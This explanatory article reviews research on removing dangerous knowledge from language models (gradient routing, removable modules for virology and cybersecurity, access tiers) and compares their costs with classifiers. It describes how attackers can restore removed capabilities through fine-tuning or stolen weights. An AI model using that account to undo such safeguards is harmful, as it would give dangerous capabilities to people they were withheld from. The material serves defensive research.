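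Once a module predicts virology text well, unlabelled virology text produces smaller errors, so the core learns less from it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In an experiment with children's stories, it made gradient routing better than filtering at removing a topic whenever some of the stories on that topic were unlabelled. Filtering lacks this effect because any document the filter misses trains the whole model. However, gradient routing made the model somewhat worse on everything else, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

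### Modules that a provider can switch off

Two later projects made the method more practical. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, reserving a small part of every layer for biology. After they deleted that part, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary one. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed the same amount, while one treated with standard unlearning needed only 13 million. Training with their method took about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

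They also measured absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, came closest to a tiered system. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The core is always active, and the provider chooses which modules to switch on for each user. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and switching on all four worked about as well as switching on one. The model closely matched separate models trained on filtered data. In tests of models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between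 users with and without a module widened with model size, though Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

A model can still know something about a subject after the relevant module is switched off. When half of the training data had no labels, the modular model without that module predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. The filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. The modules were clearly better than filtering here, but neither result would reassure someone worried about a dangerous capability.

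The test of resistance to fine-tuning was also mild. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what they removed. They don't know how later training, such as refusal training, would affect the separation. They tested the modules that Wybitul imagined, but not the idea of detecting an active module and then checking the user's permission.

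### Whether removal suits cybersecurity

Dangerous biology depends largely on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked, and they contrast it with offensive language. Filtering toxic text out of training data has sometimes made it easier to get models to produce such text, probably because being offensive takes no special knowledge.

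Hacking falls in between. A filter could remove articles about known attacks, but a programmer who understands how software handles memory can often work out how that software might fail, and Mythos Preview's hacking skill seems to have grown out of general coding ability in the same way. Removing enough programming text to prevent this would leave a model that few programmers wanted. Roland and colleagues call such abilities entangled and accept that in some cases no method may separate them cleanly.

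Their cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted the text of other papers. That is weak evidence of whether a model without the module would find fewer flaws in a program. The Lisp module learned from code, but one programming language is closer to a body of facts than to a general skill.

Supplying the missing information is also easier in cybersecurity. A model looking for flaws can examine the program itself, and if it runs as an agent with web access, it can look up published descriptions of similar flaws. Removing the capability would also hurt defenders, since a model that can't recognize a flaw can't help fix it.

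A developer could instead leave specialized training out of the public model, as OpenAI does by reserving GPT-5.6-Cyber for Daybreak Red. But OpenAI's general model was still better than the Cyber model at finding flaws, so this withheld little beyond some skill at building exploits. For cybersecurity, controlling who can use a capable model looks more promising than trying to remove its capabilities.

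### What two tiers would cost

Suppose a company wants a public tier and a trusted tier, and one training run costs $100 million. It can train one model and put classifiers on the public tier, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. It can train two models, one on filtered data, for about $200 million. Or it can train one model with a removable module for $100 million to $106 million, if the overhead Shilov and colleagues measured also applies to large models.

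| | One model with classifiers | Two trained variants | One model with a removable module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One run, plus the classifiers | Two runs, or one run and a shorter second stage | One run, possibly 5–6% more expensive |
| Running | One model, with a check on every request | Two models, each with its own machines | One slightly larger model |
| Changing what the public gets | Retrain the classifiers | Retrain or fine-tune a variant | Retrain the model, unless a module already covers the subject |
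| Giving out the public version's weights | Hands over the full capability | Withholds it until someone restores it | Withholds it until someone restores it, if the developer deletes the module first |
| Largest test described here | Commercial models | 6.9 billion parameters | 5 billion parameters |

Two variants needn't cost twice as much as one, because the company can train a shared model on filtered data, copy it, and teach the withheld subject only to the trusted copy. Attackers restore a filtered model in much the same way, so anything that lowers the cost of building the trusted copy also lowers theirs. Running the second model may then be the larger expense. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 occupies about five accelerators even if only one trusted customer is using it. Each module added about 6% to the number of parameters in the model that Roland and colleagues tested.

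The company could also store knowledge of the withheld subject in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it trains after the shared model and attaches to it. Roland and colleagues found that adapters did about as well as their modules when every document had a label and only one adapter was active. For just two tiers, an adapter may be better because it is simpler. Modules work better if the labels are poor or customers need different combinations of subjects.

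For a model that stays on the company's machines, classifiers are hard to improve on. The company can change them quickly, while a module helps only with dangers the developer foresaw before training.

Removal is more useful for sealed copies in customers' own data centers than for models anyone can download. If the hardware works as intended, the customer can't use fine-tuning, the cheapest method, to restore what the developer removed. If the seal fails, a thief still has to rebuild the most dangerous knowledge because the copy lacks it. Downloadable models have no seal to prevent fine-tuning. Filtering them is still worthwhile because it costs so little. But if the missing data are public and restoring the ability costs less than $100, a developer shouldn't publish a filtered model that would have been too dangerous to publish unfiltered.
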